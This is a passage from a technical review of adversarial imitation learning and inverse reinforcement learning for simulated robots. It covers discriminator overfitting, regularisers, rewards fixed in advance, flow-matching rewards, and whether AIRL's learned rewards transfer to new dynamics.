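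On the simulated Hopper robot, with one demonstration, the average shortfall from the expert's return was as follows. A negative number means the policy did better than the expert.

| Steps in the task | Behavioural cloning | TV-AIL |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3 | 16 |
| 500 | 571 | −6 |
| 1,000 | 2,543 | 33 |
| 2,000 | 6,241 | −32 |

A two-step example shows how an agent can learn the right action through matching in a state that no demonstration covers. The agent starts in state 1 or state 2 with equal probability. The expert's action keeps it in these two good states, and any other action sends it permanently to a bad state. Both demonstrations happen to start in state 1, and one moves to state 2 on the second step.

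Behavioural cloning has no data on what to do in state 2 at the first step, so it picks one of the two actions at random and fails a quarter of the time overall. TV-AIL gets no direct information about that choice either, because both actions create the same mismatch at the first step. But the wrong action puts the agent in the bad state at the second step. Neither demonstration visits that state, so TV-AIL has to choose the expert's action in state 2 to reduce the mismatch at the second step.

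Xu and colleagues prove that for a whole class of tasks like this, the policy loses at most about

min(1, √(S/m))

of return, where S is the number of states, m is the number of demonstrations, and each correct step earns 1. The loss doesn't grow with the length of the task. It can be as large as 1 with few demonstrations because no later step corrects the final action. In a test with 20 states, 1,000 steps and one demonstration, TV-AIL lost 0.71 on average and behavioural cloning lost 999.

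The proof assumes a finite number of states, known dynamics and an exact solution to the matching problem. It also assumes that every wrong action leads to permanent failure, and that the expert's action can lead from any good state to any other. Hopper comes closer to meeting the condition on wrong actions than loading a dish rack does, because a badly wrong action in Hopper makes the robot fall and ends the episode, while the arm loading the rack can often recover from a poor movement.

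Without such structure, the advantage can disappear. In the worst case, each starting state leads to a separate sequence, so later steps contain no information about mistakes elsewhere. The loss can then grow in proportion to the task's length.

The theory also relies on a finite number of states, because its mechanism depends on the policy returning to states that appear in the demonstrations. In a continuous space, a policy almost never returns to exactly those states, so every policy has the same, maximum mismatch. The theory helps to explain why one demonstration can be enough when mistakes have obvious consequences, but on a continuous task like Hopper, the explanation also requires a discriminator that treats nearby states as similar.

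### Discriminators that memorise

Camera images make memorisation easier because they contain many details that identify a recording but are irrelevant to the task. Żołna, Reed and colleagues (2019) measured this in *Task-Relevant Adversarial Imitation Learning*, using simulated robot arms and 100 human demonstrations per task.

GAIL could train a robot arm to lift a red block, but it failed when the researchers added a blue and a green block that the arm could ignore. The discriminator had memorised the initial positions of the blocks in all 100 demonstrations, so it could recognise a policy episode from the first image, before the arm had done anything.

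Two further tests support this explanation. In the first, the researchers recorded 25 extra demonstrations and kept them out of training. The discriminator's outputs approached 1 on the training demonstrations but fell below 0.5 on the new ones, so it classified expert behaviour as the policy's. In the second, the policy's training episodes started from block positions copied from the demonstrations, so the discriminator could not use those positions to tell the policy from the expert. The policy then performed much better, even though the evaluation still used new positions.

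These experiments used a version of GAIL that stops an episode early once the policy starts to do well. Żołna and colleagues added this because the policy's success can make the reward worse. Early in training, the discriminator can distinguish the policy from the demonstrations by its clumsy movements. As the policy improves, that difference disappears and the discriminator has to rely more on irrelevant details. A policy that has just learned to lift the block may then get no more reward for lifting it than for doing anything else.

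Random changes to the images, such as cropping, rotation and altered brightness, reduced the overfitting but did not remove it. They raised the best average score in the first 12 hours of training from about 115 to 165 out of 200 without the extra blocks, and from about 5 to 30 with them. Making the discriminator less flexible overall also has a limit, because it must detect where the red block is to reward lifting it, and a network that can locate the red block can also locate the other two.

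To test the effect of complete memorisation, the researchers replaced the discriminator with a rule that gave every expert image a reward of 1 and every policy image a reward of 0. The policy still reached about half the score of their corrected method on the simple lifting task, probably because its replay buffer also contained the demonstrations with their reward of 1. With the extra blocks, it learned nothing useful. Some success at imitation is therefore weak evidence that the discriminator has learned a sensible reward.

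Testing on held-out demonstrations is a more direct check of whether the discriminator generalises, and even a set of twenty recordings is large enough to hold a few out. The split has to be by whole recordings, because almost every randomly held-out step would have a near-copy in the training set, and a discriminator that had memorised that set would appear to generalise.

If every demonstration differs from the policy's samples in the same way, held-out demonstrations won't reveal the difference. When Żołna and colleagues changed the colour of the gripper in the demonstrations, GAIL's performance on lifting fell, and more demonstrations with the recoloured gripper would not have helped. *SeMAIL* (2023) reports a similar failure when the expert and the policy performed the same task in front of different background videos. The discriminator of an earlier method, V-MAIL, gave the policy's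 behaviour a probability near zero, leaving almost no useful reward. When the discriminator received only the task-relevant parts of the scene, its output was close to 0.5.

*Towards Generalisable Imitation Learning Through Conditioned Transition Estimation and Online Behaviour Alignment* (Gavenski, Leonetti and Rodrigues, 2026) gives its discriminator the differences between successive states instead of the states themselves, because the teacher's states stay fixed throughout training and are easy to memorise. It also limits adversarial training to ten passes with a low learning rate, after another method has trained the policy. The adversarial stage raised the reward only slightly but made the results more consistent.

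## Constraining the reward network or fixing the reward in advance

A reward network flexible enough to recognise good behaviour can usually also memorise twenty demonstrations. Most remedies make memorising harder by adding a term to the network's loss or changing its layers. A few methods instead derive the reward from the demonstrations before the policy trains, so they don't need a classifier.

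### Costs that change slowly along a trajectory

Weight decay is the simplest penalty, but Finn and colleagues considered it often too weak for guided cost learning, because equal changes to two weights of a network can have very different effects on the cost. They penalised the cost's behaviour over time instead. Writing cₜ for the cost at step t, their more general penalty is

Σₜ [(cₜ₊₁ − cₜ) − (cₜ − cₜ₋₁)]²,

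and it applies to demonstrations and policy samples alike. A cost that falls steadily through 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0 incurs no penalty. A cost of 4 that dips to 0 for a single step incurs 16 + 64 + 16 = 96.

The other penalty suits tasks that end at a goal, such as getting a plate into a slot. It encourages the cost to fall along each demonstration:

Σₜ [max(0, cₜ − cₜ₋₁ − 1)]².

Finn and colleagues describe the aim as a strict decrease in cost, but the printed formula penalises only rises of more than 1 per step. If the −1 in the formula were +1, it would penalise any step where the cost fell by less than 1.

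Neither penalty, as printed, prevents the network from memorising the demonstrations. A network that outputs a cost of 0 at every recorded step and 10 everywhere else is constant along each demonstration and nearly every policy sample, so it incurs almost no penalty. The penalties mainly remove jagged costs, which are hard to reoptimise. Finn and colleagues found that slowly changing costs could represent every behaviour they tested and that the second penalty improved performance. That penalty would make little sense for a running robot, which has no goal to approach.

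### Limiting the discriminator's slope

Blondé, Strasser and Kalousis (2020), in *Lipschitzness Is All You Need To Tame Off-policy Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, trace most optimisation problems in replay-based adversarial imitation to peaks in the reward around the expert's data. A peak in the reward produces a peak in the Q-function, which the policy then overfits to. They therefore limit how steeply the discriminator's output can rise.

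A function is k-Lipschitz if its output changes by at most k per unit of distance between inputs. The gradient penalty encourages this by adding

λ E[(‖∇D(x)‖ − k)²]

to the discriminator's loss, where x is a random point on the line between an expert example and a policy example. It constrains the slope only near the sampled points, and each update takes longer because it has to differentiate a derivative. Spectral normalisation divides every weight matrix by its largest singular value, the most that the matrix can stretch any input. With standard activation functions, the whole network is then 1-Lipschitz everywhere.

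The slope limit comes from work on the Wasserstein distance, which equals

W(P, Q) = max over 1-Lipschitz f of { E_P[f] − E_Q[f] }.

Suppose the expert always releases the plate at one point on the rack and the policy always releases it 0.3 units away. An unrestricted classifier separates the two points perfectly, and its loss is the same at any distance above zero. A 1-Lipschitz function can drop by at most 0.3 between the points, and by at most 0.1 if the policy moves to 0.1 units away, so moving closer counts as an improvement.

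Many imitation methods use the slope limit without the Wasserstein loss. Blondé and colleagues keep the ordinary classification loss, partly because the Wasserstein version showed no consistent advantage in experiments with image GANs. They got similar results when they penalised only slopes above k, so the upper limit is what matters.

The effect of a slope limit depends on the units. If the rack's edge is 1 unit long and the log-odds have a slope of at most 1, they vary by at most 1 along the edge, so a discriminator centred on 0.5 stays between 0.38 and 0.62. This prevents narrow spikes at recorded points, but it also weakens the signal when the policy releases every plate at the wrong end. If positions are measured in centimetres on a 50 cm rack, the same limit lets the log-odds vary by 50, which barely restricts the discriminator.

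A smooth reward also helps keep the Q-function smooth. Suppose two nearby runs stay equally far apart at every step. With γ = 0.99, their returns over 100 steps can differ by at most 63 times the maximum possible difference between their first rewards. If the runs instead drift 10% further apart at each step, the factor is about 57,000. Blondé and colleagues call this effect compounding variations. Limiting the reward's slope is therefore not enough to keep the Q-function smooth, because the dynamics and the policy can also magnify small differences.

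Their experiments used up to ten demonstrations per task, each cut down to about 50 state-action pairs. Training without a slope limit performed worst of the alternatives they compared, and they concluded that the limit was necessary for learning anything in their computational setting.

### Limiting the information the discriminator receives

Peng, Kanazawa and colleagues (2018), in *Variational Discriminator Bottleneck*, put noise inside the discriminator. An encoder turns each state s into a Gaussian distribution E(z | s) over codes z, and the discriminator classifies a random draw from it. The loss gains the term

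β (E[KL(E(z | s) ‖ N(0, I))] − I_c),

averaged over equal numbers of expert and policy states. The KL divergence is an upper bound on how much information the code carries about the state, and I_c is the permitted amount. After each update, β rises if the divergence exceeds I_c and otherwise falls, but never below zero. With a fixed β that was too small, the method performed like GAIL. With one that was too large, it learned quickly at first but ended up worse.

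Telling two equally common classes apart without error takes one bit of information, or 0.69 nats. Peng and colleagues set I_c to 0.5. If that is in nats, a classifier reading the noisy codes can be right at most about 95% of the time. The policy's reward uses the mean of the code instead of a random draw, so it can distinguish the classes more accurately than this.

They tested the method, called VAIL when applied to GAIL, on a simulated humanoid that had to copy motion-capture clips. Each adversarial method learned a skill from one clip of about 100 samples. The table shows the average joint rotation error in radians.

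| Method | Backflip | Cartwheel | Dance | Run | Spinkick |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIL | 0.74 | 0.84 | 1.31 | 0.17 | 1.07 |
| GAIL with gradient penalty | 0.62 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.12 | 0.64 |
| VAIL | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.13 | 0.34 |
| VAIL with gradient penalty | 0.46 | 0.31 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.31 |
| Hand-designed reward | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.19 |

The regularisers made little difference on running because the task was easy. On the acrobatic skills, the bottleneck cut GAIL's error by roughly half or more, and adding the gradient penalty usually helped further. Of the three methods tested, only VAIL learned to run from a video clip.

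The bottleneck can improve the reward as well as the policy. Peng and colleagues added it to AIRL, learned a reward in a maze with two internal walls and used that reward to train a new policy in the mirror image of the maze. Without the bottleneck, the average return was about zero, with or without a gradient penalty. The bottleneck alone raised it to 74, although results varied widely between runs. With both regularisers it was 157, compared with 153 for the expert. In a simpler maze, the gradient penalty alone did as well as the bottleneck.

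The bottleneck keeps whatever best separates the two datasets, which may have nothing to do with the task. If the gripper's colour differs between the datasets, the encoder can use all the information it is allowed to pass on to encode colour. Later results are also mixed. Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Dual On-Policy Distillation from Expressive Teacher*, found that VAIL succeeded on 85% of attempts at picking up a block, compared with 28% for GAIL, but on 57% of attempts at rotating a cube in a robot hand, compared with 93% for GAIL.

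### Treating policy samples as unlabelled

Xu and Denil (2019), in *Positive-Unlabeled Reward Learning*, argue that GAIL mislabels some policy samples by treating all of them as negative examples. This labelling is reasonable for an untrained policy, but not once the arm places some plates correctly. They instead treat the demonstrations as successes and the policy samples as an unlabelled mixture of successes and failures.

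If a fraction η of the mixture consists of successes distributed like the demonstrations, then

(1 − η) E_fail[−log(1 − D)] = E_π[−log(1 − D)] − η E_expert[−log(1 − D)].

The right-hand side gives the loss on failures without anyone having to identify them. The full loss is

η E_expert[−log D] + max(−b, E_π[−log(1 − D)] − η E_expert[−log(1 − D)]),

with a small slack b ≥ 0. Without the max, a flexible network could raise D to 1 at the recorded points and send the loss to minus infinity.

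The max also limits how far training pushes down the discriminator's output D on the policy's samples. If η = 0.5, b = 0 and D is 0.9 at every demonstration, the second term stops contributing once D falls to 0.68 on the policy's samples, whereas GAIL's loss would keep pushing D towards zero there. The change makes memorisation less likely but doesn't rule it out, because a network that has memorised every recording still achieves the lowest possible value of the modified loss.

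The main drawback is having to guess η. The true share of successes rises from near zero to near one during successful training, but implementations usually keep η fixed. *Offline Learning from Demonstrations and Unlabeled Experience* (2020) uses 0.5 throughout, and Orsini and colleagues found that 0.7 worked well on most of their tasks. Without the max, the ideal output is ηρ_E/ρ_π, which exceeds 1 wherever the policy visits a state less than η times as often as the expert. Early in training, this happens along most of the expert's path. Xu and Denil nevertheless report that the method beat a robust GAIL baseline by a large margin.

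### Clipping rewards and shortening the horizon

Clipping caps the size of the reward at a chosen limit. This prevents one overconfident output from dominating an update of the Q-function, but makes all rewards beyond the limit indistinguishable. Besides helping with FAIRL's exponential reward, clipping brought small gains for −log(1 − D) and none for the other rewards that Orsini and colleagues tested.

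A lower discount factor limits how much errors in the reward can accumulate. If the learned reward is too high by 0.1 at every step, the return is too high by 10 at γ = 0.99 but only by 3.3 at γ = 0.97. The quantity 1/(1 − γ), often called the effective horizon, is 100 steps at γ = 0.99 and about 33 at γ = 0.97. The discount factor was among the most important settings in Orsini and colleagues' study, and values from 0.97 to 0.99 worked well on every task.

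Xu, Doshi-Velez and Hsu argue in *On the Effective Horizon of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) that a shorter horizon can also reduce overfitting when the reward is fitted. They find that a horizon shorter than the true one often gives better results, because it restricts which policies the reward can produce. This restriction is clearest when the reward depends only on the current state. All actions are then equally good at γ = 0, so no such reward can fit the recordings or their quirks, and raising γ makes more policies possible. A reward on states and actions can produce any policy even at γ = 0, so a short horizon gives no comparable protection against overfitting. A horizon that is too short also leaves out an action's later consequences.

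### Which regularisers helped

Orsini and colleagues compared seven regularisers in a study of more than 50 design choices. They used ten tasks with 11 demonstrations each. Five tasks involved simulated walking and running robots, and the other five came from three exercises for a simulated five-fingered hand, two of which were used once with human demonstrations and once with artificial ones. They trained over 120,000 agents with randomly chosen settings, dropped the clearly bad options and trained over 250,000 more. Each option's score is the 95th percentile of performance among the agents that used it, which is roughly the result to expect from the best of 13 random attempts.

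Spectral normalisation performed best overall. The gradient penalty, dropout and weight decay were only slightly worse, and about equal to each other. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, worked best at unusually high rates, removing 50% of the inputs and 75% of the hidden units. Dropout and weight decay are standard in supervised learning, but Orsini and colleagues had not seen either used in earlier adversarial imitation work. A single hidden layer was enough for the discriminator on every task.

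Regularisation mattered mostly on the harder tasks. On HalfCheetah, Hopper, Walker2d and Ant, a well-tuned agent performed excellently without an explicit regulariser, although Blondé and colleagues had called a slope limit necessary using the same four environments. The discriminator's learning rate explains part of the disagreement. Without a regulariser, the best rate was 0.000001, at least a hundred times lower than the policy's. Orsini and colleagues suspect that such slow learning acts as a regulariser.

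In a later version of their paper, Blondé and colleagues reply that the successful alternatives also make the discriminator smoother. Dropout at rate r multiplies each layer's Lipschitz constant by 1 − r, and weight decay on the last layer keeps the output from changing too fast. This explanation fits both sets of results, but it makes their claim weaker and harder to refute. The discriminator seems to need some smoothness but not an explicit penalty on its slope.

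Orsini and colleagues scored every agent with the environment's true reward, which someone learning a reward from demonstrations wouldn't have, so a method that needs a precisely tuned learning rate is less attractive in practice than in their results. The gradient penalty, spectral normalisation, dropout and weight decay were all fairly insensitive to the discriminator's learning rate, which is a good reason to use one of them. Input scaling often had more effect than the choice of reward formula or reinforcement learning algorithm. On Ant it also interacted strongly with the regulariser, as one would expect if limits on the discriminator's slope depend on the units of its inputs.

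### Demonstrations from people

Most benchmarks use demonstrations from trained agents, which are easy to produce in large numbers. Orsini and colleagues had both agent and human demonstrations for two hand-manipulation tasks, opening a door and hammering a nail, and the best settings depended on which kind they used. With human demonstrations, regularisation helped more, and smaller discriminators with lower learning rates worked better. Treating policy samples as unlabelled gave the best results on both human datasets once the other settings were tuned, though it did not stand out elsewhere.

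Giving the discriminator the expert's actions as well as the states usually helped with artificial demonstrations and hurt with human ones, probably because of timing. People sometimes pause to think, and they decided for themselves when the task was finished, while the simulated agent always had exactly 200 steps. The agent could therefore follow a person's path only at a different speed, which required different actions.

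The same mismatch may explain why GAIL's reward did better than AIRL's on the human data. AIRL's reward corresponds to the reverse KL divergence, which is infinite if the policy visits a state that the expert never does. The Jensen–Shannon divergence behind GAIL's reward is bounded, so an unavoidable mismatch adds only a limited penalty. Two tasks are too few to settle this, and some of the hammering demonstrations had such low returns that they were probably failures. The results do show that tuning a method on artificial demonstrations can select the wrong settings for human ones.

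Human demonstrators also differ from each other, and a discriminator can learn one person's habits as if they were part of the task. *Regularizing Adversarial Imitation Learning Using Causal Invariance* (2023) tests a penalty intended for experts from different settings. In a simple navigation task, ten expert trajectories reached the target through different intermediate points. The penalty consistently improved the policies that GAIL and AIRL learned.

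### Rewards computed before the policy trains

Even with a well-regularised discriminator, the reward changes throughout training. Q-learning already has a moving target, because each estimate of Q depends on other estimates. Blondé and colleagues point out that a changing reward makes the target move more. They tried two standard ways of rescaling returns to compensate. Neither helped, and both made results on Hopper and Walker2d significantly worse, apparently because the scaling relied on outdated rewards.

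*Random Expert Distillation* (Wang, Ciliberto and colleagues, 2019) avoids this by estimating the expert's support, the set of state-action pairs that the expert might visit. It uses two networks. The first has random weights that never change, and the second is trained on the demonstrations alone to predict the first one's outputs. The reward is exp(−σe²), where e is the prediction error and σ sets how fast the reward falls as the error grows. The reward is close to 1 near the demonstrations, because the second network was trained there. Far from them the error is usually large, so the reward is close to zero.

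However, the error is not guaranteed to be large in unfamiliar regions. If the second network happens to predict well in one, the reward there stays high, since no policy samples correct it. Where the reward is nearly zero, it gives a policy that is far from the demonstrations little indication of which way to move.

A reward based on support also does not depend on how often the expert visits each state. If an expert's 100-step recording includes 30 steps with the plate held above the slot, a policy that holds it there for all 100 steps gets nearly the full reward at every step.

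*Primal Wasserstein Imitation Learning* (Dadashi, Hussenot and colleagues, 2020) takes frequency into account. At each step of an episode, it matches the policy's state-action pair to the nearest unused expert pair and gives a reward that falls with the distance between them. With one 100-step demonstration, each expert step can be used once. The hovering arm therefore earns the full reward for 30 steps, and then the program has to match it with more and more distant parts of the recording. The total distance under this greedy matching, which the policy is trained to reduce, is an upper bound on the true Wasserstein distance.

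With a reward fixed in advance, the score of an unfamiliar state doesn't depend on how a network extrapolates. If the reward is exp(−5d), for example, where d is the distance, it is 0.61 at distance 0.1 and 0.007 at distance 1. The ranking of states is as sensible as the distance measure, but the differences in reward soon become too small to learn from as the distance grows. For joint angles and speeds, dividing each coordinate by its spread in the demonstrations is a reasonable start. For camera images, pixel distance is a poor measure of whether the plate is in the slot. The reward also depends on which expert steps the episode has already used, so the same state and action can receive different rewards at different times.

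Both papers report good imitation on simulated control tasks without adversarial training. A support estimate can also work alongside a learned reward. *Support-weighted Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2020) multiplies the discriminator's reward by a support score, so that a high reward far from the demonstrations counts for less. Similarly, for reward models trained on human ratings, Xu and Denil train a classifier to recognise states like the rated ones and set the reward to zero elsewhere.

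### Rewards from flow matching

Flow matching is a way to train generative models, and its training error can serve as a measure of distance from the data. For a state-action pair x₁, the program draws Gaussian noise x₀ and a number t between 0 and 1, and forms the mixture xₜ = (1 − t)x₀ + t x₁. A network v predicts the direction from noise to data, and the average squared error is

Dist(s, a) = E[‖v(xₜ, t) − (x₁ − x₀)‖²].

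The error tends to be small for pairs like those in the training data and larger for unfamiliar ones. Training such a network on the demonstrations and then freezing it would give another fixed reward.

Wan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *FM-IRL*, keep training it instead. Their network takes an extra input that tells it whether to model the expert's data or the policy's, and a discriminator compares the two errors. The 2026 method, FA-OPD, adds a temperature of τ = 0.1. The log-odds then simplify to

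r(s, a) = [Dist_policy(s, a) − Dist_expert(s, a)] / τ.

As both models improve, this reward approaches a multiple of log(ρ_E/ρ_π), which an ideal ordinary discriminator also learns. Flow matching therefore changes how the network generalizes between recorded pairs, but not the reward that training aims for. Earlier methods such as DRAIL do the same with diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from data. The 2026 version needs more computation because it uses 100 random draws to estimate each distance.

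Far from both datasets, the reward is a small difference between two large errors. If the expert distance is 3.0 and the policy distance is 2.8, the reward is −2, and misestimating the expert distance by 5% changes the reward by 1.5. According to the 2025 paper, such an expressive discriminator easily overfits to the expert's data and can give misleading rewards in unseen states. Both versions therefore also pull the policy towards actions that the flow model generates. The 2025 version does this with state-action pairs that the model generates, and the 2026 version does it in the states that the policy visits.

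Wan and colleagues (2026) report that a frozen flow model gives poorly calibrated scores as the policy changes. This is a reason not to fix a learned density in advance. It applies less to the Wasserstein reward, because its score far from the data comes from an explicit distance.

### Results at equal numbers of demonstrations

The 2026 paper compares several adversarial methods with different amounts of expert data. In the maze, the demonstrations covered 25% to 100% of the possible situations. For the two-legged robot Walker2d, they contained 1,000 to 2,500 state-action pairs.

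| Method | Maze success, 25% coverage | Maze success, 100% coverage | Walker2d return, 1,000 pairs | Walker2d return, 2,500 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIL | 65% | 86% | 903 | 965 |
| AIRL | 81% | 87% | −7 | −5 |
| DRAIL | 81% | 86% | 1,459 | 3,067 |
| Behavioural cloning with a diffusion model | 53% | 89% | 1,573 | 2,468 |
| FA-OPD | 83% | 97% | 3,027 | 4,369 |

FA-OPD ranked first in every column, though only narrowly in the maze with sparse data. An adversarial method with a Wasserstein loss scored 901 on Walker2d with 1,000 pairs and 2,458 with 2,500 pairs, so the Wasserstein loss gave no advantage over GAIL when data were scarce.

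FA-OPD also generalized better to unfamiliar situations. In the block-picking task, Wan and colleagues increased the random variation in the starting and goal positions to as much as 2.25 times that in the demonstrations. FA-OPD's success rate barely changed, while several other methods fell to zero. But FA-OPD fell behind diffusion-based cloning when the demonstrations were very poor, scoring 99 to cloning's 247 on Walker2d when the expert's return was only 265.

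It is unclear how much of this is due to the reward, because FA-OPD's policy also learns from the generated actions. Without those actions, the policy learned block-picking more slowly and less well. Weighting them too heavily also slowed learning.

The baselines were also weak. AIRL's near-zero returns on Walker2d suggest that training failed, not that 2,500 pairs are too few. Orsini and colleagues got excellent results on the same robot from 11 demonstrations reduced to about 550 pairs, using an ordinary discriminator without explicit regularisation. Wan and colleagues gave all methods the same policy network, learning rates and batch sizes, which is fair in one sense but doesn't tune the settings to each method. Neither group tested the fixed support or Wasserstein rewards, so we can't tell from their results whether a fixed reward or a well-tuned discriminator makes better use of a few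 demonstrations.

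## Which reward is recovered and whether it can be reused

Most experiments on adversarial imitation score the policy that training produces. To reuse the reward, for example to train an arm with a longer gripper, the reward alone must be enough to train a new policy to achieve what the expert wanted in new conditions. A method can imitate the expert very well and still produce a reward that is useless for this.

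### The flat discriminator

If GAIL's policy imitates the expert perfectly, the ideal discriminator outputs 0.5 at every state-action pair that the expert or the policy visits. The reward is then about 0.69 at all of these pairs, so training a new policy on it would not favor any of them over the others. In *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Fu, Luo and Levine (2017) therefore consider GAIL's discriminator unsuitable as a reward.

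Dai, Almahairi and colleagues (2017) explain in *Calibrating Energy-Based Generative Adversarial Networks* why this happens in GANs generally. The discriminator is the generator's only training signal. If it rated some samples above others, the generator would move towards those samples and stop matching the data. The two networks can therefore reach equilibrium only when the discriminator gives every sample the same rating.

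One remedy is to give the generator a second training signal, such as an entropy bonus. The incentive to produce varied samples can then balance the incentive to produce highly rated ones, so the discriminator's ratings need not become uniform. If the loss compares average costs, the final cost of a sample is −log p_data plus a constant wherever there is data. Adding the same bonus to the ordinary GAN loss doesn't recover this cost. In GAIL with an entropy bonus, the discriminator can remain informative only to the extent that the policy fails to match the expert.

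In practice, GAIL never reaches the perfect solution, and the final discriminator reflects the remaining differences between the expert and the latest policy. If that policy's only fault is pressing the plate too hard, the discriminator may no longer penalise dropping it, because the policy stopped doing that much earlier in training.

### Putting the policy's probabilities into the discriminator

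Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), the method that Fu and colleagues proposed, applies Finn and colleagues' structured discriminator to single steps:

D(s, a) = exp(f(s, a)) / [exp(f(s, a)) + π(a | s)].

The algorithm computes π(a | s) from the current policy and trains only f. The policy's reward is the log-odds,

log D − log(1 − D) = f(s, a) − log π(a | s),

and adding this up over an episode gives the return under f plus an entropy bonus. This supplies the second signal.

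When the policy matches the expert, D is again 0.5 everywhere. In AIRL, this means that exp(f) equals π, so f(s, a) = log π_E(a | s), where π_E is the expert's policy. In the earlier example, the expert chooses the three slots with probabilities 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. GAIL's final reward is 0.69 for each slot. AIRL's f is −0.22 for the first slot and −2.30 for each of the others, a gap of 2.08, the same as maximum likelihood gives.

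Under the maximum entropy model, log π_E(a | s) equals Q(s, a) − V(s). This difference, called the advantage, measures how good an action is compared with the overall value of the state.

Working with single steps has a cost, because the best reward now depends on the policy being trained. The ideal f during training is

f(s, a) = log π_E(a | s) + log(d_E(s) / d_π(s)),

where d_E and d_π are the frequencies with which the expert and the policy visit the state. The second term disappears only when the policy visits states as often as the expert does. In return, AIRL avoids the product over a hundred time steps. With 50 demonstrations on each of four control tasks, the trajectory version worked only on the simplest, a pendulum. AIRL did about as well as GAIL, scoring 1,239 against 1,359 on Ant and 1,840 against 1,643 on HalfCheetah.

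### Why the advantage is a poor reward to reuse

Suppose someone takes r(s, a) = log π_E(a | s) as the reward and trains a new policy on it, with the usual entropy bonus. Try V = 0 in every state. Then Q(s, a) = log π_E(a | s) + γ × 0, and

V(s) = log Σₐ exp Q(s, a) = log Σₐ π_E(a | s) = log 1 = 0,

so the guess was right. The optimal policy is exp(Q − V) = π_E. The transition probabilities never entered the calculation, so the result is the same in any environment. With a longer gripper or a heavier plate, training on this reward still reproduces the expert's old actions, which behavioural cloning could have done with much less work.

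The advantage is one of many rewards shaped by the original dynamics. Fu and colleagues use a three-state example, adapted here to the arm, to show how such rewards fail. The arm starts each trip at a sink. Turning left takes it to an empty rack, and turning right takes it to a full one. Any action at a rack releases the plate and returns the arm to the sink. The true reward is +1 for a step at the empty rack and −1 for a step at the full rack, where the plate breaks.

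Now shape this reward with Φ = 1 at the empty rack, −1 at the full rack and 0 at the sink, without discounting. This moves the reward one step earlier, so turning left earns +1, turning right earns −1, and steps at the racks earn nothing. The best policy is unchanged. But suppose someone then swaps the racks:

| Racks | Turn | True reward per trip | Shaped reward per trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original positions | Left | +1 | +1 |
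| Original positions | Right | −1 | −1 |
| Swapped | Left | −1 | +1 |
| Swapped | Right | +1 | −1 |

An arm trained on the shaped reward now breaks a plate on every trip.

The failure comes from storing the shaping as a function of the action. If the program instead computes Φ(s′) − Φ(s) from the rack that the arm actually reaches, turning left after the swap earns −1, so the arm turns right. Shaping of this form cancels under any dynamics. Fu and colleagues state a theorem that only a reward that depends on the current state alone can be safe under all dynamics. Their example proves this for rewards that depend on the action, but the theorem is too strong for rewards that also take the next state as input.

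### Separating the reward from the shaping

AIRL's solution is to give the shaping its own network. The discriminator uses

f(s, a, s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s),

where g is the reward to keep and h absorbs the shaping. After training, the programmer normally discards h.

With deterministic dynamics and a true reward r(s) that depends only on the state, the advantage is r(s) + γV(s′) − V(s). A perfectly trained f equals it, so

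g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s) = r(s) + γV(s′) − V(s).

The terms that depend on the next state are γh(s′) and γV(s′), and those that depend on the current state are g(s) − h(s) and r(s) − V(s). If each pair can be matched separately, h equals V plus a constant and g equals r plus a constant. The constant matters only when episodes can end early.

Matching them separately requires what Fu and colleagues call decomposability. Two states are linked if some state can lead to either of them in one step, or if a chain of such links connects them. The dynamics are decomposable if all states are linked. A maze in which the agent can stand still or move to a neighbouring square satisfies this, because from any square the agent can reach either that square or its neighbours in one step, which links them.

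In the example of the arm with two racks, the states are not all linked. The sink can lead to either rack, which links the racks to each other, but no state can lead to both a rack and the sink. Every trip visits exactly one rack, so adding 10 to each rack's reward changes every trip's return by the same amount. AIRL could therefore learn rewards of 11 for the empty rack, 9 for the full rack and 0 for the sink. If someone later removes the empty rack and allows the arm to wait at the sink, this reward would make the arm break plates instead of waiting.

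The guarantee also fails if the true reward includes a penalty for motor torque, which depends on the action. Rawat and Rust point out that letting g depend on actions doesn't solve this, because changes in g can then be offset by changes in h. Random dynamics also make the split of f into g and h only approximate, because the ideal f, log π_E(a | s), is the same whatever state comes next, while γh(s′) varies with the next state.

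### The first transfer tests

Fu and colleagues first tested AIRL on random problems with 16 states and four actions, where only state 0 gave a reward. When g depended only on the state, AIRL recovered the true reward up to a constant. When the learned reward depended on both state and action, AIRL recovered a shaped advantage instead. They then drew new transition probabilities and trained a policy on each learned reward. The policy trained on the state-only reward was optimal, while the other did barely better than acting at random.

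In the second test, a point had to reach a goal in a small maze by going around the left side of a wall during training and the right side during testing. Only AIRL with a state-only reward consistently reached the goal. The rewards that used actions encouraged the agent to follow its old path, which the wall now blocked.

The third test trained a four-legged simulated ant to run, then shrank and disabled its two front legs. A policy trained on AIRL's state-only reward turned the ant to face forwards and crawled with its hind legs, scoring 130. A policy trained on the true reward scored 316. The policy that GAIL had learned with four working legs scored −59, and the trajectory version with a state-only reward scored −43.

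These results made AIRL the standard method for learning reusable rewards, but they are weak evidence about reward networks because, in the maze and ant tests, the reward term g was linear and only the shaping term h was a neural network. Restricting the reward to states also lowered the imitation score on HalfCheetah from 1,840 to 892. In a harder mirrored maze, AIRL's rewards failed until Peng and colleagues added their information bottleneck.

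### What demonstrations can identify

Suppose two state-only rewards, r and r̃, lead to the same maximum entropy policy. Then there is a function φ of the state such that

r̃(s) = r(s) + γE[φ(s′) | s, a] − φ(s) for every action a.

Neither reward depends on the action, so the average of φ over next states must be the same for every action in a given state s. With deterministic dynamics, φ must be equal at all the states that can follow s, and decomposability extends this equality to all states. So φ is constant, and the two rewards differ by a constant.

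With random dynamics, only the average of φ over next states has to agree across actions. The 16-state problems had four actions, so each state gives three equations, for a total of 48 equations in 16 unknown values of φ. With randomly drawn transitions, normally only constant φ satisfies them all. Decomposability alone doesn't guarantee that φ is constant when the dynamics are random, although Fu and colleagues treat it as if it did in their proof.

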